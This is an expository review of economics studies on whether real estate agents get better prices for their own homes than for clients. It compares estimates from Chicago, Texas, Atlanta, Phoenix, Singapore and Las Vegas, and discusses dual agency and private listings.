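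Levitt and Syverson argue that better houses can't be the answer because an attractive house should sell quickly. Their own estimates don't really support this. When they added controls for the age, style and materials of the house, the extra wait fell from 16.9 days to 11.0. If better houses sold faster, it should have risen. (The same step added the listing agent's number of sales, but that seems to account for only a day or two.)

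The effect depends on what makes the house better. Houses with "granite" in the listing sold for over 9 percent more than otherwise similar houses and took 12 days longer. Those with "gourmet", presumably describing the kitchen, sold for about 6 percent more and took 9 days longer. But houses described as "immaculate" sold 13 days sooner, and those in "mint" condition sold 11 days sooner. So if agents' houses have expensive features missing from the records, these could explain both the premium and the extra wait. If agents just keep their houses in better condition, this could explain the premium, but it would cause the comparison to understate the extra wait.

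Agents might also be more patient than their clients. To test this, Levitt and Syverson calculated how impatient a client would have to be to give up 3.7 percent of the price to avoid 9.5 days of waiting:

(1 + r/365)^9.5 = 1.037

The solution is r = 1.40, an interest rate of 140 percent a year. With their estimates from comparing each agent with the same agent's clients, 2.9 percent and 6.5 days, the rate would be about 160 percent. Hardly anyone who can get a mortgage is that impatient. Levitt and Syverson add that earlier research found home sellers surprisingly impatient, and that agents' advice may be part of the reason.

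This is a good argument against a general difference in patience, but some sellers have deadlines. A family that has already bought its next house, or that must move for a job by September, may accept a low offer for reasons unrelated to interest rates. Broxterman and Zhou suggest that agents' and clients' sales may differ in this kind of urgency, and point out that it is hard to observe in the data. The calculation also assumes that the client could have gained the full 3.7 percent just by waiting, which is doubtful if much of the premium has other causes.

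A willingness to take risks is a less likely explanation. Agents' income already depends on house prices, as Levitt and Syverson note, so a fall in the market reduces both their income and the value of their home. If anything, this should make them more cautious than other sellers when they sell their own homes.

Levitt and Syverson also conclude that agents' concern for their reputation doesn't protect clients, since there would be no gap if it did. That conclusion may be too general. Broxterman and Zhou describe a 2020 study by Turnbull and colleagues, which followed agents who became partners or principal brokers in their firms. In those positions, they appeared to do as well selling clients' houses as selling their own, perhaps because they had more to lose from a bad reputation.

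### Texas houses and condominiums

Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2005), in *Conflicts between principals and agents*, made a similar comparison at about the same time as Levitt and Syverson, using Texas sales from 1998 to 2002. Agents owned about 3.2 percent of the houses, nearly the same share as in Chicago. Their houses sold for about 4.5 percent more than comparable client-owned houses, and up to 7 percent more in some versions of the model. There was no detectable difference in how quickly they sold.

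Rutherford and colleagues had roughly expected a premium without a longer wait, because in their theory greater effort shortens the time on market and a higher price lengthens it. They therefore treat the premium as evidence that agents do less well for clients. But the same pattern would appear if agents lived in slightly nicer houses and sold clients' homes no differently from their own, so this result depends even more than the Chicago one on how well the model controls for the houses' condition.

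Two years later, Rutherford and colleagues studied condominiums in the same Texas market. Units in a condominium building tend to be much more alike than houses, so the records are likely to miss fewer differences between them. The data covered 21,051 listings, of which about 9,500 never sold. Looking only at completed sales could mislead, because the condominiums that sell may differ from those that don't. They therefore used a statistical correction that estimates which kinds of property tend to sell and adjusts the price comparison accordingly.

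Agents' own condominiums sold for 3 to 7 percent more than clients', depending on the model. This time they also took longer to sell, but only by about 3 percent according to Broxterman and Zhou, or about three days on a three-month sale. This difference may partly reflect how the MLS counts days. The condominium data don't show when an owner relists a property, so the count restarts when a client switches agents. Agents selling their own property don't switch, so their recorded selling times may be more complete.

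Agents got about as large a premium on their own condominiums as on their own houses. This doesn't fit very well with the premium coming mostly from agents owning better homes, or from clients' ignorance of prices. Either explanation predicts a considerably smaller premium for condominiums, because units are more standard and an owner can easily see what the one upstairs sold for. But condominiums can still differ a good deal inside, and the records may not show a new kitchen or bathroom.

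### Do agents really wait longer?

Newer studies mostly find smaller premiums and no extra time on the market. *Examining Both Sides of the Transaction* (Hayunga and Munneke, 2017), one of the largest, covers more than 200,000 sales in the Dallas–Fort Worth area from 2002 to 2013. It identifies agents by matching the names of buyers and sellers with the state's file of licensed agents, rather than by relying on remarks in listings. This should catch agents who don't mention their license, though some people who share an agent's name could be mistaken for agents.

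A simple regression by Hayunga and Munneke gave results much like those from Chicago. Agents' own houses sold for 5.0 percent more and took about four days longer to sell. But they object to treating price and time as separate outcomes, since a seller who waits longer can usually expect a better price. They estimated the two together, using the number of similar houses for sale nearby to help separate the effects. The premium fell to 2.1 percent, and the difference in time was no longer statistically significant. In the version of the paper published in 2021, the premium was 1.4 percent, according to Broxterman and Zhou.

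Hayunga and Munneke's results don't quite support their conclusion that agents don't generally advise clients to sell too quickly. The joint model compares the waiting times of houses that sell for the same price. If agents hold out for better offers on their own houses, and any other seller who held out as long would get the same price, then agents would wait longer than their clients but no longer than other sellers who got that price. The joint model would therefore find no difference in time. The model does show that waiting can't explain the whole premium, since agents still get 2.1 percent more than other people who wait equally long.

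The premium is also lower in the joint model because that model compared agents with private individuals and controlled for foreclosures, which sold at steep discounts. The simple regression compared agents with all other sellers, including companies and banks selling foreclosed houses. Xie (2018), another study in Broxterman and Zhou's review, found that agents' premium is much larger against lenders and government agencies than against individual sellers. The choice of comparison group probably matters less in Chicago, where only 0.4 percent of the houses had listings that mentioned foreclosure.

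Broxterman and Zhou also cover the Lopez study and a 2017 study by Bian, Turnbull and Waller, which again estimated price and time on the market together. The table compares all of these results.

| Study | Agent-owned premium | Agents' own homes' time on market |
|---|---|---|
| Levitt and Syverson, Chicago houses | 3.7% | 10% longer |
| Rutherford and colleagues, Texas houses | 4.5% | No clear difference |
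| Rutherford and colleagues, Texas condominiums | 3.0–7.0% | 3% longer |
| Hayunga and Munneke, simple regression | 5.0% | 4 days longer |
| Hayunga and Munneke, price and time together | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| Bian and colleagues, price and time together | 1.8% | 49% faster |
| Xie | 1.5% | No clear difference |
| Lopez | 1.6% | 8% faster |

Broxterman and Zhou describe the trend in the premium as "freakonomics versus econometrics, and econometrics is winning". They think better models may well reduce the premium to zero. They also read the faster sales in Bian and colleagues and in Lopez as evidence that agents work too little for clients. The 49 percent figure needs some caution because it comes from the same kind of joint model as Hayunga and Munneke's and is much larger than any other estimate.

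If agents' own houses sell for more without taking longer to sell, weak effort for clients explains this at least as well as bad advice does. Both could also occur, and their effects on time on market could roughly cancel out. Time on market is therefore a much weaker test of bad advice than Levitt and Syverson suggest.

The Chicago and Texas results for houses may also disagree less than they seem to. The Texas sales date from 1998 to 2002, and most of the extra wait in Chicago comes from earlier years. In 2000–2002, agents' own houses in Chicago took only 2.5 days longer to sell, with a margin of error of about eight days either way, so there is no clear difference there either. But agents still got 2.9 percent more for their own houses, and it is hard to see how waiting two or three more days could have earned them that.

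## Whether agents simply own better houses

To check whether agents simply own nicer houses, Levitt and Syverson used only the recorded features and a short list of words from the listings. Liu, Nowak and Smith used much more of the listing text in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2018). With this added text, the agent-owned premium fell by more than half in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the paper in 2020, but the estimates below come from the 2018 version.

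This is the best evidence that clients lose less than the Chicago study suggests. It doesn't rule out a loss, partly because a better-motivated agent might have recommended new paint and carpet to a client.

### How fresh paint can look like bad advice

Suppose that fresh paint adds 2 percent to the price of a house and that the sales records don't mention paint. Half of agents' own houses have fresh paint, but only a fifth of clients' houses do. The regression then credits some of the value of paint to agent ownership, and the omitted-variable bias in the premium is

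2% × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6%

or $1,800 on a $300,000 house. Five small improvements with the same pattern would create a false premium of 3 percent, even if agents got exactly the same price for any client's house in the same condition.

Liu and colleagues distinguish a house's quality, meaning its workmanship and materials, from its condition, which changes with upkeep. Comparing houses on the same block doesn't fully control for either. Comparing two sales of the same house controls for quality, but not for a new kitchen installed between the sales.

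Unlike buyers, researchers don't see the condition of a house, but the listing agent has been inside and writes a short description for the multiple listing service (MLS). Liu and colleagues give the example of two houses in the same Phoenix-area neighborhood that sold within two weeks of each other in October 2002. Both had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and about 1,480 square feet, but one sold for $124,000 and the other for $88,000.

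The description of the expensive house praised its custom kitchen, pool and spa. The cheap house needed cleaning, cosmetic repairs and new plaster for its pool. The expensive house sold for about 15 percent more than the regression predicted without the descriptions, and the cheap one for about 16 percent less. Including the descriptions reduced the errors to about 1 and 4 percent.

### Choosing the words

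The descriptions contain more than 50,000 different words across the two cities. Liu and colleagues corrected the spelling, turned plurals into singulars, and removed words such as "the" and "and", along with phrases such as "owner agent" that only repeat who the seller is. They then kept the 2,000 most common words in each city and recorded which of them appeared in each house's description.

To choose among the 2,000, they used a method called LASSO. An ordinary regression picks the coefficients that make its squared errors as small as possible. LASSO adds a penalty for the size of the coefficients on the words, so it minimizes

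sum of squared errors + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ₂₀₀₀|)

where θ₁ is the coefficient on the first word, and so on, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. (The full version also adjusts the penalty for each word.) A word that barely improves the prediction isn't worth its penalty, so its coefficient becomes exactly zero and the word drops out.

Liu and colleagues ran this twice in each city, once to find words that predict the price and once to find words that predict whether the owner is an agent. They then put every word that either run selected into an ordinary hedonic regression with no penalty. Economists call this double selection.

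Predicting the price alone isn't enough, because it would miss words like "paint". The first run keeps words such as "dock" and "waterfront" because they go with much higher prices, but agents are no more likely than anyone else to own a house with a dock. Fresh paint has a small effect on price, so the word could easily drop out, even though it is much more common in listings for agents' own homes. Leaving out several such words can create a large false premium, as the example of the five small improvements shows.

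In Atlanta, the procedure chose 383 words that predicted price and 224 that predicted agent ownership, or 586 in total without duplicates. In Phoenix, it chose 613 in total. Levitt and Syverson had picked their 61 words and phrases themselves, including subjective ones such as "fantastic" and "tasteful". Fewer than half of the Atlanta words also appeared on the Phoenix list, so one fixed list would probably work poorly across cities.

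### The results in Atlanta and Phoenix

The data cover about 105,000 sales in Atlanta from 2007 to 2016 and 275,000 in Phoenix from 2000 to 2013. Agents owned about 2 percent of the houses in Atlanta and 6 percent in Phoenix. Liu and colleagues left out foreclosures, other distressed sales, and houses that resold quickly. Unlike the Chicago model, theirs controls for floor area and lot size.

The table shows the agent-owned premium for occupied houses. Each estimate compares houses sold in the same quarter and the same zip code or census tract, a smaller area of a few thousand people.

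| Words included | Atlanta, zip code | Atlanta, census tract | Phoenix, zip code | Phoenix, census tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Levitt and Syverson's list | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Words chosen by double selection | 1.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) | 1.7% | 1.5% |

When Liu and colleagues leave the listing text out of their analysis, they find premiums close to those in the Chicago and Texas studies. Levitt and Syverson's word list explains part of the premium, and the longer lists explain considerably more.

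The premium was even smaller for vacant houses in Phoenix. Combining Liu and colleagues' estimates puts it at about 0.1 percent within zip codes, once the model includes the selected words, and 0.6 percent within census tracts. This fits poorly with the view that agents routinely shortchange clients, since a client with an empty house should be at least as easy to talk into a quick sale as one who still lives there.

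Adding 600 variables to a regression can change its results by accident. Liu and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the descriptions so that each house got one written for another house. Among occupied houses, the premium with shuffled text was 3.0 percent in Atlanta and 3.6 percent in Phoenix, almost the same as with no text. With the real descriptions it was 1.7 and 1.5 percent, which indicates that the text contains real information about the houses. The researchers also chose the words using half of the sales and estimated the premium on the other half, which gave 1.6 percent in both cities.

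### What an insignificant premium means

The Atlanta estimate of a 1.5 percent premium is not statistically significant, which means that chance alone could fairly often produce a gap of that size if the true premium were zero. This doesn't show that the true premium is zero. The estimate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.5 percent. That interval includes both zero and the 2.9 percent that Levitt and Syverson found when they compared each agent's own house with the same agent's clients' houses.

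The estimate within census tracts, 1.7 percent, falls just short of significance at the 10 percent level, and it isn't significantly different from the 3.3 percent that Liu and colleagues found without controlling for text. The Atlanta data therefore can't rule out a premium of zero, and they don't firmly establish that controlling for text reduces the premium within census tracts.

Liu and colleagues tried to answer this concern with simulations. They generated artificial sales with a known premium, from zero to 3 percent in half-point steps, and ran their procedure 500 times for each value. They report that the procedure reliably detects premiums as small as 1.5 percent in Atlanta and 1 percent in Phoenix.

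The actual Atlanta estimate is too imprecise for that. With a standard error of 1.0 point, a true premium of 1.5 percent would be significant at the 5 percent level only about a third of the time. The simulations may understate the uncertainty because they give each sale its own independent random error, while the real standard errors also allow for errors that several sales share, for example because one agent handled them all.

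To make the two groups more alike, another test kept only occupied houses in areas where some agent had sold their own house, listed by agents who had sold at least one house of their own. In this sample, the Atlanta premium fell to 1.0 percent even without the text, and was 1.4 percent with it. Neither figure is significant. The small premium here is therefore due to the choice of sample rather than the text.

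Phoenix has about eight times as many agent-owned sales as Atlanta, so its estimates are much more precise. The premium there remains overall, but it varies a lot between periods.

| Period in Phoenix | Premium, no text | Premium, selected words | Same, restricted sample | Extra days on market, selected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% (not significant) | 0.1 (not significant) |
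| 2004–2006 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% | −2.0 (not significant) |
| 2007–2009 | 4.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% (not significant) | 9.8 |
| 2010–2013 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.9 (not significant) |

Liu and colleagues point out that in the restricted sample the premium is statistically insignificant in 2000–2003 and 2007–2009. But the estimate for 2007–2009 is twice the significant one for 2004–2006, and is insignificant because it is less precise. Only the 2000–2003 estimate looks close to zero.

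The premium in Phoenix also rose over time, with or without the text, whereas in Chicago it fell. By 2010 anyone in Phoenix could look up their neighbors' sale prices, so clients' ignorance of past prices is unlikely to explain the rise. Agents may have kept other advantages, or more clients may have needed to sell quickly after the housing crash, even among the sales that remained after Liu and colleagues removed distressed ones.

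Agents didn't generally wait longer to sell their own houses. With the selected words, the difference over the whole period was 0.7 days in Atlanta and 1.7 days in Phoenix, neither significant. The exception was the Phoenix housing bust, when agents' houses took about ten days longer to sell and still got 1.9 percent more. This matches Levitt and Syverson's theory well, but it is one significant result among six periods in two cities, so it may be due to chance.

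### Improvements that an agent could have suggested

With the selected words included, the premium measures only how much more agents get for their own houses than for clients' houses in the same condition. A listing agent also advises the client on how to get a house ready for sale, and a weak incentive could make that advice worse too.

Suppose painting a house costs $3,000 and raises its price by $6,000. An agent who sells it for a client earns $90 of the increase. To get it, the agent has to persuade the client to spend the money, find a painter and perhaps list the house a week later. Many agents wouldn't bother. An agent who paints their own house gains about $2,700. If this happens often, clients lose money because nobody advised them to paint, and a regression that controls for paint leaves this loss out of the estimate. Economists call paint a "bad control" in this case because it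 is partly a result of what the study is trying to measure.

This objection is serious because the listing words that predict agent ownership in Phoenix include "new paint", "new carpet", "new lighting", "faucet" and "remodel". Agents' listings are less likely than clients' to contain "newer", "maintained" or "pride of ownership". Agents' houses therefore seem to stand out more for recent work than for years of careful upkeep. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are more likely to improve their houses, mostly in modest ways.

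Their comparison of repeat sales supports this. It follows the same house from one sale to the next, so its location and original construction can't explain why it sells for more when an agent owns it. In Phoenix the premium in these sales was 2.9 percent without the text and 1.3 percent with it. More than half of the premium thus seems to come from things that changed between sales, such as a new kitchen, or from changes in how the listing described the house. (In Atlanta the premium fell from 6.2 to 2.0 percent, but the margin of error is more than four points either way.)

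None of this shows that clients' agents are to blame for the missing improvements. An agent may have put in the new kitchen for their own use, and clients may turn down good advice because they can't afford to follow it. Florida Realtors (2025), a trade association, reports that sellers often skip fresh paint and similar work, mostly because inexperienced agents rush the house onto the market or because the sellers themselves can't or won't pay for the work up front.

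Even where the agent is at fault, the client loses less than the difference in price. The client in the example sells for $6,000 less but saves $3,000 on paint. The 4.1 percent premium in Phoenix therefore overstates the harm, because it includes the full value of every improvement without subtracting its cost. The 1.7 percent premium leaves out most of the harm from missed improvements. It could still overstate the harm from bad advice about offers, since a short description can't cover everything about a house's condition.

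An early draft, *Some Remarks on Real Estate Pricing* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2017), concluded that the distortions in the earlier studies "do not exist", and the 2018 version likewise concluded that there is no agency problem. These conclusions go too far, given the premium that remains in Phoenix and the improvements that agents may fail to suggest. In the abstract of the published version, Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020) argue more cautiously that the earlier premiums suffer from omitted-variable bias and "dissipate" once the model includes the text.

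A similar problem arises with older sellers. *Aging and Housing Returns* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that older people earn lower returns when they sell their homes. Their houses have had fewer major renovations and are more often in poor repair, but older people also sell more often through pocket listings and to investors, which may suit an agent who wants many quick sales.

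The working paper also finds that reforms making private listings more transparent reduced both pocket listings and the gap in returns between older and younger sellers. A listing rule doesn't change the condition of a house, so at least part of that gap probably came from how agents sold the houses. This doesn't test the agent-owned premium, but a rule change can separate the effect of a house's condition from the effect of how it was sold in a way that adding more controls cannot.

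### Whether agents describe their own houses differently

Using listing text as a control assumes that agents describe their own houses and clients' houses in about the same way. Suppose agents mention every new faucet in their own houses but mention clients' faucets only when the whole kitchen is new. The regression would estimate a high value for the word "faucet" because in clients' listings it goes with an expensive kitchen. Applying that value to agents' houses, including those with only a new faucet, would attribute too much of their price to the kitchen and make the agent-owned premium look too small. If agents said less about their own houses than about clients', the error would go the other way.

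Bian, Waller and colleagues (2017), in *Why Disclose Less Information?*, found that agents give slightly less information when listing their own homes than when listing clients' homes. They studied nearly 200,000 listings in central Virginia from 2007 to 2013, and measured the information in each by counting the words and adding ten for every photo. The average listing had 74 words of public description and eight photos. This study is separate from the one on price and time on market by Bian, Turnbull and Waller.

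Agents' own houses scored about 4 points lower than similar houses owned by clients, a difference equivalent to less than half a photo. Among houses listed for more than about $300,000, the difference was 11 points, or roughly one photo. The published version, Bian, Contat and colleagues (2021), reports the same pattern.

Bian and colleagues think that agents do this on purpose. A buyer who sees photos of an elaborate Tuscan-style kitchen may never visit a house they would have liked in person. Expensive houses with very sparse listings sold for about 1.8 percent more than similar houses with fuller listings. Among cheaper houses, those with sparse listings sold for about 7 percent less, perhaps because their buyers assume the agent is hiding something. These are only correlations, and houses that photograph well may simply get more photos.

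If Bian and colleagues are right, agents may put too much into clients' listings because clients can easily count photos and may see a short listing as lazy. Agents would then be working hard on what the client can see, whether or not it helps sell the house, which is a different problem from doing too little.

The differences in Virginia are too small to cast much doubt on Liu and colleagues' results. In Phoenix, agents wrote slightly more about their own houses, an average of 437 characters against 426 for clients' houses. Liu and colleagues also argue that agents can't easily exaggerate, since most of the important words describe things a buyer can check. That is a good answer to worries about false claims, but agents could still differ in which true details they mention.

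Photographs could help, because they show a kitchen's condition even if nobody describes it. Bian and colleagues could only count photos, because their data didn't include the images. Computers can now analyze photos at scale, but no published study seems to have used them to compare agents' own sales with clients' sales. Photos would measure condition better than text does, though they still couldn't show whether a client's agent should have suggested repainting.

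### What this means for the Chicago estimates

Liu and colleagues didn't reanalyze the Chicago sales, which ended in 2002, and only their first Phoenix period overlaps with those sales. In that period, the premium for agents' own homes is 2.5 percent without controls for the listing text, close to the 2.9 percent in Chicago for 2000–2002. It falls to 0.9 percent after controlling for selected words in the listings. This comparison favors the view that agents mostly have better houses.

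Their results also weaken Levitt and Syverson's finding that the premium is larger where houses on a block differ more. Liu and colleagues divided neighborhoods into three groups by how much the houses varied in size. Without controlling for text, the Phoenix premium was 2.8 percent in the most uniform neighborhoods and 4.0 percent in the most varied. After controlling for the selected words, it was 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Most of the pattern therefore seems to come from differences between houses that are missing from the usual records, and little from clients' difficulty in judging prices.

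The comparison by income is less clear. In Phoenix, the premium with the selected words was 2.2 percent in poorer neighborhoods and 1.2 percent in richer ones, which would make sense if poorer clients know less about the market. In Atlanta, the premiums were 1.2 and 1.5 percent, which is not a clear difference.

The 3.7 percent premium in Chicago already accounts for Levitt and Syverson's list of words. Replacing that list with the words chosen by double selection removes a little under half of the remaining premium in Phoenix and about a fifth to a quarter in Atlanta. Similar reductions in Chicago would lower the 3.7 percent premium to between 2 and 3 percent, and the 2.9 percent premium from comparing agents with their own clients to between 1.5 and 2.3 percent. This is only a rough guess, since the cities and years differ, but even 1.5 percent of the median Chicago house price is about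 $3,100.

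## Agents as buyers and landlords, and sales with unusual conflicts

Agents seem to pay less than other people when they buy a home. Agarwal, He and colleagues (2019), in *Do real estate agents have information advantages in housing markets?*, found that agents in Singapore bought their own homes for 2.54 percent less than other buyers paid for comparable ones. If agents simply preferred better-kept houses, they would pay more when they buy as well as get more when they sell. The finding doesn't settle the dispute, since agents may buy worn homes and fix them up. But purchases, leases and sales with an extra conflict of interest can test the theory in ways that agents' own sales cannot.

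### Agents buying for themselves

The Singapore data cover 108,534 purchases of private apartments and condominiums from 1995 to 2012. Agarwal and colleagues matched the buyers' names with the 2014 public register of agents and found 5,775 purchases by agents. Some of these buyers may have become agents only after they bought, and some who were agents when they bought had left the register by 2014. Both errors would tend to make the discount look too small. The estimated discount is still roughly S$23,000 on the average home that an agent bought.

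The main rival explanation is that agents buy worse homes. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues looked at homes that sold more than once, with an agent as one of the buyers. The discount fell to 1.5 percent, so part of the original discount probably reflects lasting differences between homes, such as the layout or the view. The check can't detect wear, so a home that was run-down when an agent bought it would still look like a bargain. But agents who renovate such homes should then sell them for more than other owners would, and Agarwal and colleagues report in a footnote that agents in Singapore got no premium when they sold. That counts against the renovation explanation, although it also fails to replicate the American results for sellers.

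An agent can get a low price by picking a home with a low asking price or by bargaining the seller down further. In logarithms, the two parts add up to the whole discount:

log(price paid / usual price) = log(asking price / usual price) + log(price paid / asking price)

Suppose an ordinary buyer chooses a home listed at $500,000 and pays $490,000, while an agent chooses a similar home listed at $497,500 and pays $478,600. The agent saves about 2.3 percent, 0.5 percent by picking a home with a lower list price and 1.8 percent by bargaining. Agarwal and colleagues report these percentages and attribute about 20 percent of the agents' discount to picking and 70 percent to bargaining.

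The bargaining figure comes from about 2,100 sales matched to online listings. Agents paid 1.8 percent less relative to the asking price than other buyers did, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Part of their advantage may come from knowing what the seller originally paid. When the asking price was far above that original price, agents bargained it down by 6.2 percent and other buyers by 3.0 percent.

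To measure how agents choose homes for themselves, Agarwal and colleagues listed the homes each agent was marketing in the month before buying and identified which one the agent bought. Agents leaned slightly toward the cheaper homes, but ordinary buyers who bought on the same day showed no such leaning when compared against the same list.

The 0.5 percent figure seems to be a misreading of this result. The regression predicts the chance that an agent buys a given home, and its coefficient of −0.005 means that a 10 percent higher asking price lowers that chance by about 0.05 percentage points, not that agents chose homes listed for 0.5 percent less. In a more direct comparison in the same paper, the asking prices of agents' purchases were 1.3 percent lower, plus or minus about 4 points. The evidence for bargaining is therefore reasonable, but the share due to picking is basically unknown.

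Other results fit the idea that agents profit from knowing more. The discount agents got as buyers was 3.1 percent in buildings where prices varied a lot and 1.6 percent where they varied little. Agents with many listings got a 3.0 percent discount, compared with 2.0 percent for those with few. In October 2010 Singapore created a regulator for agents and banned them from acting for both sides of a sale. The discount then fell from 2.7 to 0.9 percent, but with only two years of later data the change isn't statistically significant. Property websites were also spreading at about the same time, which may explain some of the fall.

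The Singapore study compares agents with all other buyers, who often have no agent. It therefore shows that agents can get better deals than the public, which Levitt and Syverson's theory requires, but not that agents get worse deals for clients than for themselves. The conflict is more direct when an agent buys a home they were marketing for a client, because a lower price saves the agent money at the client's expense.

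### Landlords who pay a flat fee

Rentals can test the effect of a per-deal fee. In Las Vegas, a landlord typically pays the agent a flat commission of around $600 once a tenant signs, so the agent should want the landlord to accept the first tenant at almost any rent. Lopez (2022), in *Is there a Principal-Agency Problem with Real Estate Agents in Rental Markets?*, examined 270,071 Las Vegas leases from 2009 to 2019 and found very little harm to landlords. Agent-owned homes rented for 0.7 percent more than other landlords' homes, about $9 a month on the average rent of $1,290.

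Nevada also requires agents to disclose when a landlord has a personal tie to someone with a license, such as a spouse, a parent or the agent's own firm. Homes whose landlords had such ties rented for 1.1 percent more. Both figures compare leases arranged by the same agent, so they don't simply reflect differences in skill between agents.

The 1.1 percent figure suggests that an agent doesn't have to own a home to work hard for it. The difference between 1.1 and 0.7 percent isn't statistically significant, so agents do about as well for relatives as for themselves. This could be because agents care about their relatives or expect to have to explain a bad lease to them.

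But the group also includes firms and trusts in which an agent has a stake, which is closer to ownership than to loyalty. The landlord may also have ties to a different agent from the one who handled the lease. The group has only 2,836 leases, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 0.6 points.

Lopez doesn't emphasize it, but a simple explanation for the small gap is that the landlord and the flat-fee agent both want a quick deal. An extra 1 percent of rent is worth about $155 over a one-year lease, while an empty home loses about $42 in rent every day, so a landlord who waits four more days to get the extra 1 percent loses money. By contrast, an extra 1 percent on the sale of a $300,000 house is worth $3,000, and waiting four more days costs the owner perhaps $300.

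Lopez suggests that landlords can also judge their agents more easily than home sellers can. Most landlords are investors, comparable rents are easy to find, and many return to the same agents. About 8 percent of the agents arranged 70 percent of the leases. Consistent with this, the premium on agents' own homes was low where rents were easy to predict and where the agent was experienced.

Better upkeep might explain all of the remaining 0.7 percent gap. Controlling only for the date, agents' homes rented for 3.0 percent more and those with a personal tie for 5.7 percent more. Adding controls for the home, the lease and the agent's experience cut these figures to 1.2 and 1.7 percent. Lopez also checked for five words, such as "new" and "renovated", and found that they made no difference, but five words are a much cruder measure of condition than the hundreds that Liu and colleagues used.

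Lopez's data also support the finding from Singapore. Agents earned more rent per dollar of purchase price than other landlords, mostly because they had paid less for their rental homes.

### Clients whose agent is also selling a house

An agent's own house may also compete with clients' houses for the agent's time. Bian, Turnbull and Waller (2015), in *Client Externality Effects of Agents Selling Their Own Properties*, treat it as a listing with an extremely high commission. Agents do best by dividing their time so that one more hour would earn the same on every house. When agents add their own house, they work longer in total but spend less time on clients' houses.

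Bian and colleagues tested this on 10,818 listings in central Virginia from 1999 to 2009. In 1,215 cases, a client's house was on the market at the same time as one the agent owned. In their main model, which estimates price and time to sale together, these clients' houses sold for 1.3 percent less (about $1,800) and took over 55 percent longer to sell (64 extra days).

The lower price appears much less consistently than the longer wait. Affected houses sold for 1.9 percent less in 1999–2006, but the difference was essentially zero in 2007–2009. A simple price regression found no significant effect. When Bian and colleagues matched each affected house with a similar unaffected one, the loss was only 0.4 percent and again not significant.

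But even among similar houses, the longer a client's house takes to sell, the more likely its listing is to overlap with one of the agent's own. Suppose an agent lists a house of their own once every 1,000 days and takes 100 days to sell it. A client's house that sells in 50 days then has about a 15 percent chance of overlapping with one of the agent's listings, and one that takes 300 days has a 40 percent chance. Client houses that overlap would therefore take longer to sell on average, even if the agent treated every client equally. A better test would compare client houses by whether the agent already had their own house for sale on the day the client's listing began.

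The agents involved were also unusually busy. The average affected client had an agent with 245 listings over the period, compared with 107 for the whole sample, and 35 percent of the affected houses were newly built, compared with 18 percent. The models control for both, but clients of busy agents might get less attention anyway. Bian and colleagues propose that agents should have to tell clients when they have a house of their own for sale. This would take little effort and seems sensible even if the true effect is small.

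### One agent on both sides

In dual agency, one agent acts for both the seller and the buyer and collects both halves of the commission. Under the usual splits, an agent who sells a $300,000 house to their own buyer keeps $9,000 instead of $4,500. A buyer with a different agent would have to offer $600,000 for the listing agent to earn as much. The extra $4,500 is a far stronger incentive than the $150 the agent would earn by holding out for another $10,000. Eight states effectively ban the practice, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2021).

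Zillow's *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026) estimates the cost from more than 15 million sales between 2023 and 2025, about 6.8 million of which met its standards for this comparison. The same individual agent represented both sides in 4.7 percent of them. Zillow took its automated estimate of each house's value three months before the sale, adjusted it for price changes in the ZIP code, and divided the sale price by the result. It then compared the median ratio in dual-agency sales with the median in sales with two agents.

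The estimated loss is about $2,165 per house, or roughly half a percent of the national median price, which the Star-Telegram gives as $403,200. The total of $1.49 billion implies nearly 690,000 sales, or close to 4.7 percent of all 15 million. Zillow therefore appears to have applied its estimate to millions of sales that it had left out of the comparison. Paul Carrillo, an economist at George Washington University, told RISMedia that economists would expect the direction of Zillow's results, but that the billion-dollar figures depend on very strong assumptions.

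Zillow also has a commercial interest in the result. It earns money by connecting buyers on its website with agents, and a buyer who goes straight to the listing agent doesn't need that service. The estimate could still be right, but outsiders can't easily check it because the sample and the estimated values are both Zillow's own.

The main rival explanation is that the houses and sellers in dual-agency sales differ from those in other sales. A seller in a hurry may accept the first buyer the agent brings, and an automated estimate may not account for a leaking roof. Zillow also compares sale prices, not what sellers keep after commission. If an agent who collects both halves of the commission cuts the total by half a percentage point, the typical seller loses almost nothing.

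Earlier evidence is mixed. In Chicago, Levitt and Syverson found that clients got about the same price whether or not the buyer had a separate agent. *Aging and Housing Returns* cites a 2015 study by Johnson and colleagues in which the effect of dual agency depended heavily on who owned the house. Dual agency was associated with prices 6.4 percent higher for agent-owned houses, but 5.1 percent lower for bank-owned houses and 25.1 percent lower for government-owned ones. This fits the idea that agents bargain hardest for themselves. But a 25 percent discount is too large to be explained by bargaining alone, and some of the government-owned houses were probably in bad shape.

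### Private listings

An agent who markets a house privately is more likely to find the buyer personally or within the same firm. The seller may gain privacy and avoid weeks of viewings, but fewer buyers learn of the house. Cory Tanzer, a Chicago broker whom Zillow quotes in its release, told RISMedia about a buyer who offered the full $699,000 for a privately listed townhouse without seeing it. The sellers asked what it might bring on the open market, so Tanzer listed it publicly. It drew more than 30 showings and sold for more than the asking price.

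Broader estimates disagree on whether private sellers lose or gain. Zillow puts the typical loss at 1.3 percent, or about $4,230, and the total at $1.36 billion over three years. Darren Hayunga, who also worked on the Dallas study of agents' own houses, found a 1.7 percent premium in the same metropolitan area. Real Estate News' *Pocket listings really do sell for more* (2026) describes that study and estimates from the brokerage Compass and from Bright MLS, a listing service.

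| Source | Sales counted as private | Price compared with other sales |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow, 2023–2025 | On the market for at most a day, with one agent or office on both sides; or never on the MLS | 1.3% lower |
| Hayunga, 2002–2022 | Entered in the MLS with zero days on the market | 1.7% higher |
| Hayunga, 2016 to May 2020 | Same | 3.3% higher |
| Hayunga, after May 2020 | Same | 0.9% higher (not significant) |
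| Compass | Marketed privately or as "coming soon", then listed on the MLS | 2.9% higher |
| Bright MLS | Never on the MLS | About 15% lower |

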